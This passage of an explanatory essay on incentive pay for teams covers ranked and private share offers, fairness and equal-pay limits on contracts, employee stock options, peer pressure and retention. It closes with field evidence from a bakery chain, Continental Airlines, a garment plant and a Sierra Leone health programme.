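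It also helps if one worker can see what the other has done. Suppose the finisher starts after the joiner and can see whether he worked. With a 20% share, the finisher works if the joiner did and idles if he didn't. If the joiner idled, both would idle and the chance of success would fall from 1 to 0.25, so a 13.3% share is enough to make him work. The owner keeps $66,700, but the shares are still unequal.

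### Keeping the ranking secret

In Winter's model, the owner announces everyone's share. *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* (Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport, 2020) shows that making offers in private lets her do better and treat identical workers equally.

If the finisher thinks the joiner will work with probability q, his own effort adds 0.25·(1 + q) on average, so he needs a share of at least

0.4/(1 + q).

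The joiner's partner needs a 40% share of output to be willing to work if he is sure that the joiner will idle, 26.7% if he thinks the chances are even, and 20% if he is sure that the joiner will work. Moving him from the first belief to the second saves 13.3 percentage points, and moving him from the second to the third saves only another 6.7. It therefore costs less to have both workers think the chances are even (53.3% of output in total) than to have one sure that his partner will work and the other sure that his partner will idle (60%).

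Suppose the owner draws one of three pairs of offers, each equally likely, and shows each worker only his own:

| Pair | Joiner | Finisher |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 26.7% |
| Second | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| Third | 26.7% | 20% |

A joiner with 40% works whatever he expects the finisher to do. A finisher with 26.7% knows that the owner drew the first or second pair, so there is at least an even chance that the joiner has 40% and will work, which is enough to make the finisher work too. A joiner with 26.7% knows that the owner drew the second or third pair, so there is at least an even chance that the finisher has 26.7% and will work, and that is enough for the joiner. A finisher with 20% knows that the owner drew the third pair, in which the joiner certainly works, so he works as well. Neither worker therefore shirks in any equilibrium. The shares add up to 55.6% on average, compared with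 60% under the public ranking.

The owner can lengthen the list in the same way, which makes the 40% and 20% offers rarer. With a long enough list, each worker almost always gets 26.7% and thinks he is equally likely to rank above or below his colleague. The table compares the arrangements.

| Arrangement | Joiner's share | Finisher's share | Owner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares at the cut-off | 20% | 20% | $60,000, or $15,000 if both shirk |
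| Equal public shares that rule out joint shirking | 40% | 40% | $20,000 |
| Ranked public shares | 40% | 20% | $40,000 |
| Private offers, ranks uncertain | 26.7% | 26.7% | $46,700 |
| Finisher sees whether the joiner worked | 13.3% | 20% | $66,700 |

Workers whose costs differ a little are also unsure of their rank. The one with the higher cost gets a larger bonus, but the one with the lower cost gets more for each dollar of effort. The owner ranks one above the other for certain only if their costs are far enough apart.

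Halac and colleagues find that the scheme does no better for the owner than public contracts if workers can prove to each other what they were offered. They suggest that this is one reason many American employers forbid employees to discuss their pay, and that rules requiring openness about pay might make pay less equal. The rules would have that effect only where firms were using secrecy in this way, and the paper offers no direct evidence that any were. Besides secrecy, the scheme requires workers to know the odds of each offer and trust the owner to stick to them. Buffa and colleagues showed that private contracts hurt an owner whom workers suspect of cutting their colleagues' shares. The scheme also can't work in a two-person partnership, because each partner can work out the other's share by subtracting his own from 100%.

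### Equal pay for the wrong reasons

An owner may also be able to prevent joint shirking by reorganising the work. In Hatakeyama's example, two consultants, Alice and Bob, owe a client an analysis and a report. If Alice does the analysis and Bob the report, the project fails unless both work. If each does half of both tasks, the chance of success is 100% when both work, 50% when one does and zero when neither does. Each consultant's effort then adds 50 percentage points whether or not the other works, so with an effort cost of 0.1 the owner can pay each of them 20% without risking a second equilibrium in which both shirk. Hatakeyama proves that a firm free to choose among a broad range of such arrangements always pays identical workers equally. A workshop can't always share tasks this way, since a joiner may be no good at finishing.

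When the owner can't change the way people work, equal pay can even be a sign that the workers are unequal. Hoffman, Kambhampati and Kaplan (2023), in *Pay Equality Among Heterogeneous Agents*, let Winter's workers differ in how much their effort matters. In the hotel example, suppose that when a worker idles, the finisher's part still comes out right two times in three, but the joiner's only half the time. The joiner then needs a 30% share to work when the finisher idles, and the finisher needs 30% to work when the joiner works. The finisher's effort matters less, which raises the share he needs, but he can count on the joiner to work, which lowers it. These two effects cancel out, so the owner pays them the same.

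Hoffman and colleagues applied this to playoff bonuses in the National Basketball Association. Every player on the team that won the 2021–22 championship received $371,233, although base pay and measured productivity varied widely. They calculated how productive the 15 players on a roster would have to be, from best to worst, for equal bonuses to be optimal, and the result closely matched the typical pattern in the league. This match is weak support because they chose two numbers to make the model fit, and many smoothly falling curves would have fitted about as well. A wish to treat teammates alike would also produce equal bonuses.

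### A test of fairness

Chen and colleagues ask what an owner loses if she has to treat her team members fairly. They call a contract fair if no member would gain by swapping shares with another, after everyone decides again whether to work. Equal shares always meet this condition. Winter's 40% and 20% shares don't, because both men would still work after the swap and the finisher would have the larger share.

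Their results are for substitutes, where a swap always leads to a single equilibrium. In their example, the joiner's 10% share leaves him $2,500 after the cost of his effort. If he swapped shares with the finisher, the finisher would stop working because 10% would be too little, and the chance of success would fall from 75% to 50%. But the joiner would get 20% of the $50,000 expected output, which is $5,000 after effort, so the contract is unfair to him.

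To remove his envy, the owner must give him at least the finisher's share multiplied by 50/75, the factor by which the team's chance of success would fall without the finisher. That is 13.3%. Chen and colleagues prove that the cheapest fair contract for any team has this form. The owner calculates a minimum share,

L = the largest value of (worker i's cut-off share) × P₋ᵢ/P,

and gives each member the larger of L and his own cut-off. With 13.3% and 20%, she expects $50,000, compared with $52,500 without the fairness test. With equal shares of 20% she would expect $45,000, the same as if she hired the joiner alone.

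This is a modest idea of fairness. The joiner adds twice as much as the finisher at the same cost, yet he ends up with $5,000 after effort and the finisher with $10,000. The swap also compares only people on the team, so a candidate the owner turned away has no complaint. Still, in any fair contract, no member's share is more than twice another's, with the possible exception of one worker who could achieve more than half of the team's chance of success alone.

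Finding the best fair team is NP-hard even when workers' contributions simply add up, although in that case the owner can get as close as she likes to the best fair profit. When contributions are substitutes in other ways, Chen and colleagues' method guarantees 24.9% of that profit. They first proved a guarantee of about 0.4%, then used an AI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to develop the better proof.

### The price of equal shares

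The best contract with equal shares earns at least 69% of what the best fair contract earns. The loss can be larger relative to a contract with no fairness rule. *Multi-Agent Non-Discriminatory Contracts* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2026) finds that an equal-pay rule can reduce the owner's profit by up to 41% when there are two workers who are substitutes. Feldman and colleagues show that the worst-case ratio of unrestricted to equal-pay profit grows slowly with the number of candidates N, on the order of log N/log log N.

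The loss is large when workers need very different shares. Suppose the owner has 100 candidates for a project worth $100,000. The first adds 19.3 percentage points to the chance of success and needs a 9.6% share. The second adds half as much and needs half the share, the third adds a third as much for a third of the share, and so on. Without restrictions, she hires everybody, gives away half the takings and keeps $50,000. If all shares must be equal, everyone she hires must get the first worker's 9.6%, so she hires only the top three and keeps about $25,100. A fair contract could earn her at most about $36,300.

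Equal shares make the owner's choice easier when workers' contributions add together. For any given share, she lists the workers who would accept it and hires those who contribute most, which takes very little computing.

Some firms limit pay differences. Ding and colleagues mention Suma Wholefoods, a British cooperative that pays everyone equally, and the Mondragon cooperatives in Spain, whose top salaries are between three and nine times the lowest, depending on the cooperative. In the example with 100 candidates, if the largest share could be at most ten times the smallest, the owner would hire 18 people and keep about $43,200. Ding and colleagues prove that with 100 workers who are substitutes, the owner keeps at least a third of the unrestricted profit under a ten-to-one limit. With two workers and a nine-to-one limit, she keeps at least 76% of it.

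## What can shares do besides motivate each holder directly?

In the models so far, a worker's share is large enough to affect how hard he works. In a large company it usually isn't, yet many large companies grant shares or options to thousands of people.

*Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees* (Oyer and Schaefer, 2004) describes a company with more than 10,000 employees and a value above $50 billion. It gave new middle managers, who earned $90,000 a year, options worth about $272,000, or three years' salary. Each grant entitled the manager to 0.00011% of the growth in the company's value, so a manager who made the company $1 million more valuable would gain about $1.10.

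Oyer and Schaefer calculated how much extra output this grant would have to produce to make sense as an incentive. At the best grant size, a slight increase would raise output by as much as it raises the manager's risk premium. In the linear model, when the best share b is small, it is roughly 1/(r·c·σ²), so the extra output b/c is r·b²σ², twice the risk premium. Using a version of the model for options, Oyer and Schaefer put the premium at $22,600 a year even for a manager who doesn't mind risk much, and the options would have to make him produce another $63,500 a year. But he receives about a ten-thousandth of a cent of each extra dollar, so he would do this only if the extra effort cost him about two cents a year.

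At a firm with fewer than 50 employees, where the manager's claim was 0.015%, the same calculation gives $10,200 of extra output for $2.60 of effort. Oyer and Schaefer find this implausible, since a boss could surely notice such valuable and easy work and reward it directly, without paying a large risk premium. But they also count watching one's colleagues as effort, which might take little out of the worker and still be valuable to the firm.

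### Colleagues who watch one another

If one of five equal partners produces a dollar less, he loses 20 cents and the other four together lose 80 cents. He therefore has too little reason to work, but the others have a financial reason to make him. They would not have that reason if all five earned a fixed wage, because his idling would cost them nothing.

Kandel and Lazear (1992), in *Peer Pressure and Partnerships*, analyse how profit sharing interacts with pressure of this kind, including shame and guilt. Shame requires somebody to see the idler, whereas guilt works even when nobody is looking. In the workshop model, suppose that each extra unit of effort spares a worker an amount p of pressure. He then chooses

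e = (b + p)/c.

With c = 1, a share of a fifth and p = 0.1, each partner adds $3,000 a month, compared with $2,000 without pressure. If a partner feels pressure in proportion to how far he falls short of the first best, the pressure costs him $700 a month and his extra effort costs him another $250. He ends up $50 a month better off.

Kandel and Lazear also use peer pressure to explain why partners often have similar occupations. A lawyer can tell whether another lawyer's brief is careless, but a bookkeeper might not be able to. In 1997 Encinosa, Gaynor and Rebitzer found that comparisons with colleagues affect how hard physicians in medical partnerships work.

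But putting pressure on colleagues is itself open to free riding, because whoever confronts the idler bears all the unpleasantness and receives only a small part of the gain. If 10,000 workers owned their company equally and one of them stopped a colleague from wasting $10,000, she would gain a dollar. She would need some other reason to speak up, or find it almost no trouble. Carpenter, Robbett and Akbar (2018), in *Profit Sharing and Peer Reporting*, suggest that people who like to return good for good and harm for harm may report a colleague to management even when they have little money at stake. In their experiment, workers who shared in profits were more willing to give management accurate information about their peers.

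Colleagues who work together for years have a stronger way to punish slacking, which is to stop working hard themselves. Suppose the owner gives each of the five workers a tenth of the takings. As before, each would choose an effort of 0.1 in a single month and gain $450 after the cost of his effort. Now suppose they can see how hard everyone works and agree that each will put in 0.5, going back to 0.1 for good if anyone slacks. Each then gains $1,250 a month after the cost of his effort. Compared with keeping to the agreement, a worker who slacks gains $800 more in the first month and $800 less in every month that follows. He keeps to the agreement if he values next month's money at least half as much as this month's.

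Each of the five then works as hard as a single worker with their combined share of 50% would. Output rises from $5,000 to $25,000 a month, and the owner's profit rises from $2,500 to $12,500, with no change to anyone's pay contract. In this model, workers need the same patience whatever the size of the team.

The same agreement would fail if the owner paid each worker a 10% commission on his own output. Nobody would lose anything when a colleague slacked, so nobody could punish him by slacking in return. Che and Yoo (2001), in *Optimal Incentives for Teams*, show that when workers deal with one another repeatedly, the best scheme can use weak, group-based incentives. Arya, Fellingham and Glover, in *Teams, Repeated Tasks, and Implicit Incentives*, give an example in which the firm should tie each manager's pay to both managers' results, even though it can measure each separately and the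 measures are unrelated. Under the informativeness principle, a colleague's result would be useless for setting pay in this case, but including it gives each manager a reason to watch the other and a way to punish him.

This explains group pay in small teams much better than it explains shares in large companies. Five people who share an office in a company of 10,000 equal owners together hold 0.05% of it, so even if they cooperated fully, each would work only as hard as someone who held 0.05% alone. No one would believe a threat by the other 9,995 to stop working because one person had stopped. A worker who plans to leave next month also has little to fear from his colleagues' anger.

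Who sees whose work may affect incentives even if people work together only once. In *Incentives in Networked Teams*, Li and Xiong (2026) study workers who first prepare a project, then decide how hard to keep working after seeing what some of their colleagues did. If efforts are substitutes, incentives depend only on how many people are working, not on who observes whom. If efforts are complements, workers respond to what they see. A finisher who sees that the joiner botched his part has less reason to finish carefully, so the joiner has more to lose by botching it.

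Li and Xiong find that a flat team is then best if total pay (bonuses plus salaries) rises with each additional colleague a worker can observe, and a hierarchy is best if it falls.

### Employees who can leave a badly run firm

*Corporate Governance by Workers* (Zhang and Zhong, 2026) examines how employee shares can discipline the manager, while most explanations concern what employees do. Employees often know whether the manager is doing his job, and if part of their pay depends on the firm's value, they may leave when he isn't. Their leaving hurts him because he holds shares too.

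Suppose a manager's effort adds e to the firm's value, in millions of dollars, at a personal cost of e²/2. His workers add another $1 million if they stay. Their outside offer is equally likely to be worth any amount from zero to $1 million, and they leave if it beats their pay. Outside investors own half the shares. The best fixed wage for the workers is $500,000, and at that wage they stay half the time. The manager then receives 50 cents of every extra dollar he creates, so he creates $500,000.

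Suppose the firm gives the workers 28% of its shares instead of a wage and cancels the shares if they leave. The manager and the investors split the rest equally.

| | Fixed wage | Shares only |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's share if the workers stay | 50% | 36% |
| Value the manager adds | $500,000 | $521,000 |
| Workers' expected pay if they stay | $500,000 | $426,000 |
| Chance that they stay | 50% | 43% |
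| Expected value for manager and investors | $750,000 | $765,000 |

When workers also hold shares, the manager works harder even though his own share is smaller. Of each extra dollar he creates, the workers take 28 cents if they stay, or 12 cents on average, which leaves 88 cents for the manager and the investors. The extra dollar also makes the workers' shares more valuable, so they are more likely to stay, and that is worth another 16 cents to the manager and the investors. Together the two gain $1.04, and the manager gets half of it, or 52 cents.

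This works only if the workers earn less than the most profitable fixed wage. At that wage, if pay falls slightly and a few more workers leave, the savings on pay offset the lost output on average. Below it, the lost output exceeds the savings. If a union pushed pay above it, the manager would gain from driving workers away, so shares would give him a reason to do his job badly. Zhang and Zhong conclude that workers with strong bargaining power should receive fixed wages.

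So much of the improvement comes at the workers' expense. In the example, the job is worth $34,000 less to them than under the fixed wage, after allowing for their outside offers, while the manager and the investors gain $15,000. The arrangement benefits whoever writes the contract but makes the economy in the example poorer.

Ordinary incentives weaken as the number of workers grows, but the effect doesn't, because each worker only has to compare his pay with his outside offer. In Zhang and Zhong's model of a manager and N workers whose combined productivity equals his, the best combined share for the workers is N/(N² + 1), which is half the firm for one worker, about 10% for ten and about 1% for a hundred.

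If workers have different outside offers, some leave before others, and each departure makes the remaining workers' shares less valuable. With the numbers above, a dollar of slacking by the manager would reduce the remaining workers' pay by 39 cents instead of 28. This disciplines him more, but it can also cause too many people to leave. Hoffmann and Vladimirov showed in 2025 that performance pay can start inefficient runs, in which workers leave because they expect others to.

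There is good evidence that employees know something about their firm that investors don't, as the model assumes. Zhang and Zhong cite studies in which employees' purchases of company stock predict its later returns, and changes in their online reviews of their employer predict next quarter's earnings surprises. There is less evidence for the mechanism itself. Tsui and Vance (2023) found that workers' plans to leave are more closely related to their trust in management when they hold equity. The model predicts this, but Tsui and Vance think the reason is that equity attracts people who trust management.

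Zhang and Zhong's prediction that safer firms will use equity and riskier ones fixed wages looks doubtful. They reason that when a firm is close to default, its shares are worth almost nothing whatever the manager does, while its wages may go unpaid, so wages give workers more reason to watch him. But in Oyer and Schaefer's sample of 798 listed American companies, only 62% of those with broad option plans had positive cash flow in 1998, compared with 93% of the others. This is an imperfect test, because a young company that loses money but has no debt may be in little danger of default, but it doesn't support the prediction.

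### Pay that follows the outside market

Companies often say that they grant shares to keep people. Any payment that an employee forfeits by leaving would do that, including a cash bonus due in three years, and cash doesn't expose him to risk. Oyer (2004), in *Why Do Firms Use Incentives That Have No Incentive Effects?*, argues that shares might be better because a company's share price often rises at the same time as its employees' outside offers. Shares then raise their pay when they are most likely to leave.

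Suppose a programmer could earn either $80,000 or $120,000 elsewhere next year, with equal chances. Renegotiating his pay or replacing him would cost the company $15,000, and the company can't cut a salary once it has agreed to it. In an article for Stanford's business school on Oyer's research, Chang (2001) describes three options. The company can promise $80,000 and renegotiate if the market salary rises, which costs it $107,500 on average. It can pay $120,000 regardless. Or it can pay $80,000 plus shares that will be worth $40,000 if the company does well and nothing otherwise.

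If the share price always moved with the market for programmers, the third package would cost $100,000 on average, and the programmer would never want to leave. If the two move together 80% of the time, it costs $105,500, because the company sometimes has to renegotiate anyway and sometimes overpays in a slump. The package is cheaper than renegotiating every time as long as the two move together more than about 73% of the time. Chang gives the example of a web specialist at a bank, whose outside offers depend on technology firms and hardly at all on the bank's share price. The bank may do better to pay him more than his colleagues in finance.

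The standard recommendation, based on the informativeness principle, is that a firm should remove the effect of market-wide luck from pay. But when a firm uses shares to keep people, that luck is what makes the shares useful. This could be one reason Aggarwal and Samwick found so little evidence of companies paying executives relative to their industry.

Oyer and Schaefer estimate that options are cheaper than adjusting wages if market salaries for middle managers move by between $5,000 and $20,000 within a few years. Such movements seem ordinary for people with scarce skills. The distribution of options also fits this explanation. In a 1999 Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of American workplaces, employees other than executives earning more than $75,000 received 61% of the value of all options granted. Those earning less than $35,000 were two thirds of the workforce and received 1.6%. A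 firm that wanted everyone to feel like an owner would be unlikely to divide its options this way.

The companies with broad option plans in Oyer and Schaefer's listed sample also had fewer employees, 970 on average compared with about 10,000, and more volatile share prices. Under the formula for the best share, companies with volatile prices should grant fewer options if the main purpose is incentives. Volatility is less of a problem if the main purpose is retention, and it may be a sign that the whole industry, including its wages, is volatile.

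The retention theory does not explain why a company uses its own shares. An index of its competitors' share prices would probably follow outside wages about as well, and it would leave out setbacks specific to the company. When a company loses its main customer, its shares collapse but its best employees can still find work at competitors, so the shares fail to retain them when the company most needs to keep them.

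### Attracting people who believe in the firm

Shares also affect who applies. Suppose two candidates differ only in how well they expect the company to do. The optimist values its options at more than their market value, so the company can hire him for less than it would have to pay in cash.

Oyer and Schaefer tested whether this could explain the option grants reported in a 2000 NCEO survey of firms with broad option plans. For each firm, they compared a middle manager's salary and options with an all-cash package that would have cost the firm the same. A manager with average risk aversion who expected the shares to rise by 10% a year would have preferred cash at three of the four firms they examined most closely. But a less risk-averse manager who expected 25% a year would have preferred the options at 205 of the 216 firms. At 25% a year, a share price more than doubles in four years.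 That is an extremely hopeful expectation, though these firms' shares had on average done even better in 1999.

Although an optimist could buy the shares himself, Oyer and Schaefer suggest that a firm may still want to include them in pay if optimists also work harder or are more willing to learn skills that only this employer needs. Employees can also defer tax on options until they exercise them. This advantage is small, but it made the difference at the one firm where the manager with modest expectations preferred options.

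The explanation is uncomfortable because it relies on employees overvaluing what the firm gives them. It also depends on the period, since the survey took place near the peak of a stock-market boom and few people would have expected 25% a year two years later.

Some firms that grant options have poor cash flow, so they may grant them to save cash. Oyer and Schaefer doubt that this is a separate motive. Employees dislike risk more than professional investors do and know little about the firm when they accept the job, so they are a cheap source of money only if they are unusually optimistic. Microsoft granted options broadly for years even though it had plenty of cash.

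Accounting rules at the time also let firms leave options out of their reported costs. Oyer and Schaefer calculated that, if this were the only benefit, a typical firm with a broad plan was spending about $3,000 a year per middle manager to raise its reported profit by $9,000. They thought firms that wasted money this way would lose out to competitors.

### Partners who choose their colleagues

In a professional partnership, the shareholders decide who else may hold shares. Levin and Tadelis argued in 2005 that this makes partnerships more selective than other firms, and that this selectivity explains why partnerships are common where clients can't easily judge the quality of the work.

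Suppose seven designers could join a firm. The best designer's work is worth $200,000 a year to clients, the next best $180,000, and so on down to $80,000. Each could earn $105,000 elsewhere, and the firm has overheads of $140,000. It charges the same fee for every designer. If clients can judge quality perfectly, the fee equals the average value of the designers' work. If they can judge it only half as well, the fee is halfway between that average and the average they expected. In equilibrium, their expectation is correct.

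An owner who pays each designer $105,000 hires anyone who adds more than that to her revenue. When clients judge quality perfectly, she hires five, because the sixth would add only $100,000. When they judge half as well, a weak designer lowers the fee only half as much, so she hires all seven. Clients know she is tempted to do this and pay less. She would earn more if she could promise to stop at five, but clients would not believe her.

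Partners who split the profit equally instead admit a newcomer only if he would raise the profit per head. To do that, he has to bring in more than the average partner takes out, which is more than $105,000. The table shows how many designers each kind of firm ends up with and its total surplus, which is revenue minus both overheads and what the designers could earn elsewhere.

| | Clients judge quality perfectly | Clients judge it half as well |
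|---|---|---|
| Owner | 5 designers, $135,000 | 7 designers, $105,000 |
| Equal partnership | 4 designers, $120,000 | 5 designers, $135,000 |

When clients can judge quality, a partnership is too choosy about whom it admits, since it turns away a designer who would be worth more there than elsewhere. The same choosiness reassures clients who can't judge quality. A client who can't tell a good legal opinion from a poor one can still see that each partner's income depends on the other partners' work.

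This adds a reason for partnerships that has nothing to do with effort. Ozdenoren and Rubanov argue that partnerships arise because professional effort is hard to measure inside the firm, while Levin and Tadelis argue that they arise because quality is hard to judge from outside it. Both explanations fit law and consulting, so the fact that lawyers form partnerships doesn't favor either one. Levin and Tadelis's argument weakens as shares become less equal, because partners have less reason to keep out a weak newcomer who receives only what he brings in.

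The incentive that shares give holders to choose good colleagues matters little in ordinary employee ownership. An engineer with a thousand shares has no vote on whom her company hires, and one bad hire lowers the value of her shares too little for her to notice.

### What happens in companies that hand out shares

Through direct incentives alone, broad share plans would have almost no effect except in very small firms. The evidence from companies is more favourable, but firm size still matters.

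Kim and Ouimet (2014), in *Broad-Based Employee Stock Ownership*, studied American companies that started ESOPs, the trusts that hold company stock for employees. Plans with less than 5% of the shares benefited both employees and shareholders in firms with a moderate number of employees, but the effects were weaker in firms with many employees. Some plans with more than 5% raised productivity and pay, but the average gains were small. Kim and Ouimet attribute the small gains to the other purposes these larger plans often serve, such as replacing wages to save cash or placing shares with friendly shareholders to stop a takeover.

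Direct incentives can't easily explain the benefits of small plans. A plan that holds 5% of a company with 1,000 employees gives each of them 0.005%, or $50 for every $1 million they add to its value. Peer pressure is a better explanation because, like the benefits, it weakens as a firm grows and people see less of one another. This pattern fits Zhang and Zhong's mechanism less well, since that mechanism doesn't depend on the number of workers. Retention could explain some of the benefit, because a firm that replaces fewer people saves money, but those savings shouldn't fade so much in larger firms.

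Hochberg and Lindsey (2010), in *Incentives, Targeting, and Firm Performance*, estimated how strongly the value of non-executive employees' options depended on the share price at each firm, and asked whether firms with stronger incentives later had better operating results. A simple comparison could mislead, because firms that expect to do well may also grant more options. They therefore used instrumental variables, a method that relies only on differences in option grants that come from outside influences.

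Firms with stronger option incentives performed better afterwards. The effect was concentrated in firms with fewer employees, in those with more growth opportunities, and in those that gave options to most employees. Hochberg and Lindsey take the last result as a sign that colleagues cooperate and monitor one another, which makes sense because a worker without options loses nothing when a colleague idles. This is the best evidence here for peer pressure, although it doesn't directly show employees monitoring one another.

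Another study, by Nicole Bastian Johnson of the University of California, Berkeley, and her co-authors, found much less. Options given to executives improved company performance, but there was no similar evidence for the rank and file, according to innovations-report's *Stock Options Improve Executive Performance but Have Minimal Effect on Rank-and-File Workers*. We would expect this if options worked only through direct incentives, since only executives hold enough of them to matter. The result is weaker evidence against an effect on retention, because a firm's profits may barely change if options merely replace other ways of keeping people at a slightly lower cost.

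On average, studies find a small positive link between employee ownership and company performance. NCEO cites an analysis of 102 studies, covering 56,984 firms, that found a correlation of 0.04, which accounts for less than 0.2 per cent of the differences in performance between firms. *Sharing Ownership via Employee Stock Ownership*, a working paper from the United Nations University, reviews more than 50 large studies from 25 years and also finds better results on average, though by no means in every case.

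Firms that combine shares with pay for group results may do better. NCEO reports that companies which adopted an ESOP while keeping broad group performance pay raised their estimated labour productivity by 12.9% between 2010 and 2015. NCEO promotes employee ownership, and companies choose whether to adopt a plan, so part of the gain may arise because well-run firms are more likely to adopt one. But the combination makes sense if peer pressure is what matters. Pay for a department's results gives a few people who see one another every day a much larger stake than a millionth of the company, large enough for them to care whether the others are working.

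## What happens to output when teams are paid a share?

Companies choose whether to grant shares, so comparing those that do with those that don't can't easily separate the effect of the shares from other differences between the companies. A better comparison is between similar teams in one organisation, some with group pay and some without. Several researchers have found or set up such cases. Most studied cash bonuses instead of shares, but team members can free ride on a bonus for the team's results just as they can on equity.

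### A bonus for the whole shop

From April to June 2014, a German bakery chain with 193 shops and 1,300 employees offered the teams in half of its shops a bonus for beating their sales targets. Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2017), in *Team Incentives and Performance*, find that the bonus raised sales and the number of customers by 3% each, and wages by 2.2%. Each dollar of bonus brought in $3.80 of sales and $2.10 of profit. The comparison is strong because the shops were chosen at random and the staff didn't know they were in an experiment.

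About seven people work in each shop, so a theory in which efforts add up would predict a weak response. The actual gain was larger, and its details suggest why. The shops served more customers, with no increase in spending per visit. The effect was stronger where property was expensive, which is where office workers come in at lunchtime and dislike queuing. Friebel and colleagues conclude that the staff became better at helping each other. For example, an assistant on a quiet shift can make sandwiches for the busy shift that follows, or leave the oven half-cleaned to serve a long queue. A bonus on each person's own sales would have discouraged this help, and the chain couldn't have paid one anyway, since it records sales only by shop.

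In the working-paper version, Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2015) study teams in which only some members had a stake in the bonus. About 30% of the staff held "mini-jobs", which pay up to €450 a month tax-free, and the chain had to exclude these workers from the bonus for tax reasons. The effect of the bonus shrank rapidly as mini-jobbers made up more of a shop's staff, and it disappeared once they worked enough of the hours. This fits complementarity, since an eager assistant achieves less beside an indifferent one. It also counts against peer pressure, because the assistants who could earn the bonus had a financial reason to push the mini-jobbers and apparently failed to. The chain didn't assign mini-jobbers to shops at random, though, so shops with many of them may differ in other ways.

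Two other results are hard to reconcile with free riding. The effect was, if anything, larger in bigger shops, and many shops sold more than the amount at which the bonus stopped rising. Shops with poor past sales improved most, probably because they had more slack to remove.

The main weakness is that the experiment covered a single chain for three months, at a time when discount supermarkets had begun to sell cheap fresh bread and the chain was already trying to improve its shops' performance. Management then gave every shop the bonus, and the gap between the two groups closed over the next six months. Friebel and colleagues take this as a sign that the effect lasts, but the gap would also have closed if the bonus had gradually stopped working everywhere.

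### One bonus for 35,000 people

In February 1995 Continental Airlines promised its 35,000 hourly employees a monthly bonus if the whole company met a performance goal. According to Aviation Week's *Continental*, the goal was to rank fifth or better each month for on-time arrivals, and the first payment was $65 per employee, or $2.3 million in total.

This provides almost no direct incentive. Even if a baggage handler could raise the airline's chance of reaching fifth place by a tenth of a percentage point, which would be remarkable for one person in 35,000, his extra effort would earn him an average of six and a half cents a month.

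Yet Knez and Simester (2001), in *Firm-Wide Incentives and Mutual Monitoring at Continental Airlines*, present evidence that the airline's bonus scheme raised performance, and departure delays fell. In their 2000 working paper, they compared the change in performance at airports where workers were eligible for the bonus with the change at airports where they weren't. This removes the effect of anything that influenced the whole airline equally, such as better weather or a new timetable.

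Their explanation is that Continental organised its employees into autonomous work groups, whose members could watch one another and see who held up a plane. But workers can also free ride by leaving the monitoring to others, so something besides the $65 must have motivated it, such as pride in the ranking or annoyance at doing somebody else's work. The production process may also have helped. A plane leaves only when the slowest crew has finished, so a worker who expects his colleagues to hurry has good reason to hurry too, and a public target could have changed what crews expected of each other.

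Continental didn't choose the eligible airports at random, so those airports may have been improving for other reasons. The comparison could also understate the gain, because a plane that leaves an eligible airport on time is more likely to reach an ineligible one on time. A flight counts as on time if it beats a fixed cut-off, so staff could manipulate the ranking by hurrying planes that would otherwise just miss the cut-off, without getting the average passenger in much earlier.

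Peer pressure seems to have worked at Continental and failed in the bakeries, though neither group of researchers observed it directly. One difference is that every hourly employee at Continental stood to gain from the bonus, while the mini-jobbers in the bakeries did not. It is probably easier to shame a colleague into working for a bonus that he will also receive.

### Group pay in place of individual pay

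The bakery assistants and the airline's employees got a group incentive on top of their usual pay, but at an American garment plant a group incentive replaced a strong individual one. Hamilton, Nickerson and Owan (2003), in *Team Incentives and Worker Heterogeneity*, studied the plant as it moved over three years from paying each worker for the pieces she finished to paying groups for what they finished together.

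The workshop model predicts that replacing individual commissions with an equal share of team output would sharply reduce output. If five workers each earn a 10% commission on their own output, each chooses an effort of 0.1. If they instead split 10% of their joint output equally, each keeps 2% of what she adds and chooses an effort of 0.02, so output falls by 80%. At the garment plant, however, productivity rose by 14% on average.

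Working in teams must therefore have changed more than the incentive. The plant changed the organisation of work and the pay together, so the figures don't show how much of the 14% came from each. The gain was largest for the earliest teams and shrank as more workers joined. If the people best suited to teamwork joined first, a manager who put everybody into teams would gain less than the early results suggest. Friebel and colleagues cite the plant as a case in which such sorting mattered a great deal, and they randomised shops partly to avoid it.

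In a laboratory experiment, Freeman, Pan and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned people to teams that split their pay equally, split it in proportion to what each member produced, or gave it all to the best performer. The teams that split pay equally were more productive than the winner-takes-all teams and about as productive as those that split it by output. If free riding were strong, splitting pay by output should have done clearly better than splitting it equally.

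### Half each for the worker and the supervisor

The theory of linked workers predicts that if two people make each other more productive, an incentive of a given size will raise output more when they share it than when one of them gets all of it. Deserranno, Caria and colleagues (2022), in *The Allocation of Incentives in Multi-Layered Organizations*, tested this in a public health programme in Sierra Leone, where health workers visit households in their villages. Each of the 372 health units in the experiment had about eight workers and a supervisor, who trains and advises them and helps them win villagers' trust.

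Everyone kept a fixed salary. In three randomly chosen groups of units, the programme also paid 2,000 leones (about $0.25) for each visit a worker made and reported by text message. The money went to the worker in one group, to the supervisor in another, and was split equally between them in the third. The remaining units got no bonus. After 18 months, the researchers asked a random sample of households how many visits they had received in the previous six months.

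| Who received the bonus | Visits per household | Visits that workers reported | Bonus paid per extra visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5.3 | 23% | – |
| Worker | 7.4 | 90% | $0.79 |
| Supervisor | 7.4 | 41% | $0.36 |
| Half each | 8.7 | 51% | $0.33 |

The last column is a rough calculation from the other figures, multiplying the visits by the proportion reported and by $0.25, then dividing by the number of visits above 5.3. Paying only the worker cost more than twice as much per extra visit, mainly because workers who kept the whole bonus reported nearly all their visits. Very few workers reported visits that hadn't happened, because the researchers checked often.

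The abstract of the experiment's published version, *The allocation of incentives in multilayered organizations* (2025), reports a 61% advantage for sharing the bonus. That figure compares the gains in visits, which were 3.4 extra visits with sharing and 2.1 when one person got the whole bonus. The total number of visits was about 18% higher with sharing. The additional visits were not shorter, and workers didn't neglect poorer households. Where workers and supervisors shared the bonus, more women gave birth in health facilities and households reported fewer fevers among young children.

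The initial division of the bonus mattered because supervisors passed on some money, but less than 10% of what they earned. In theory, the division needn't matter, because a supervisor with the whole bonus could promise part of it to her workers and would gain by doing so if sharing produced more visits. But supervisors had no way to make a binding promise, and custom held that pay belonged to whoever received it. Deserranno and colleagues estimate that these obstacles more than tripled the cost of paying a worker on the side. The initial division also matters in the workshop, where the models assume that workers don't trade shares among themselves.

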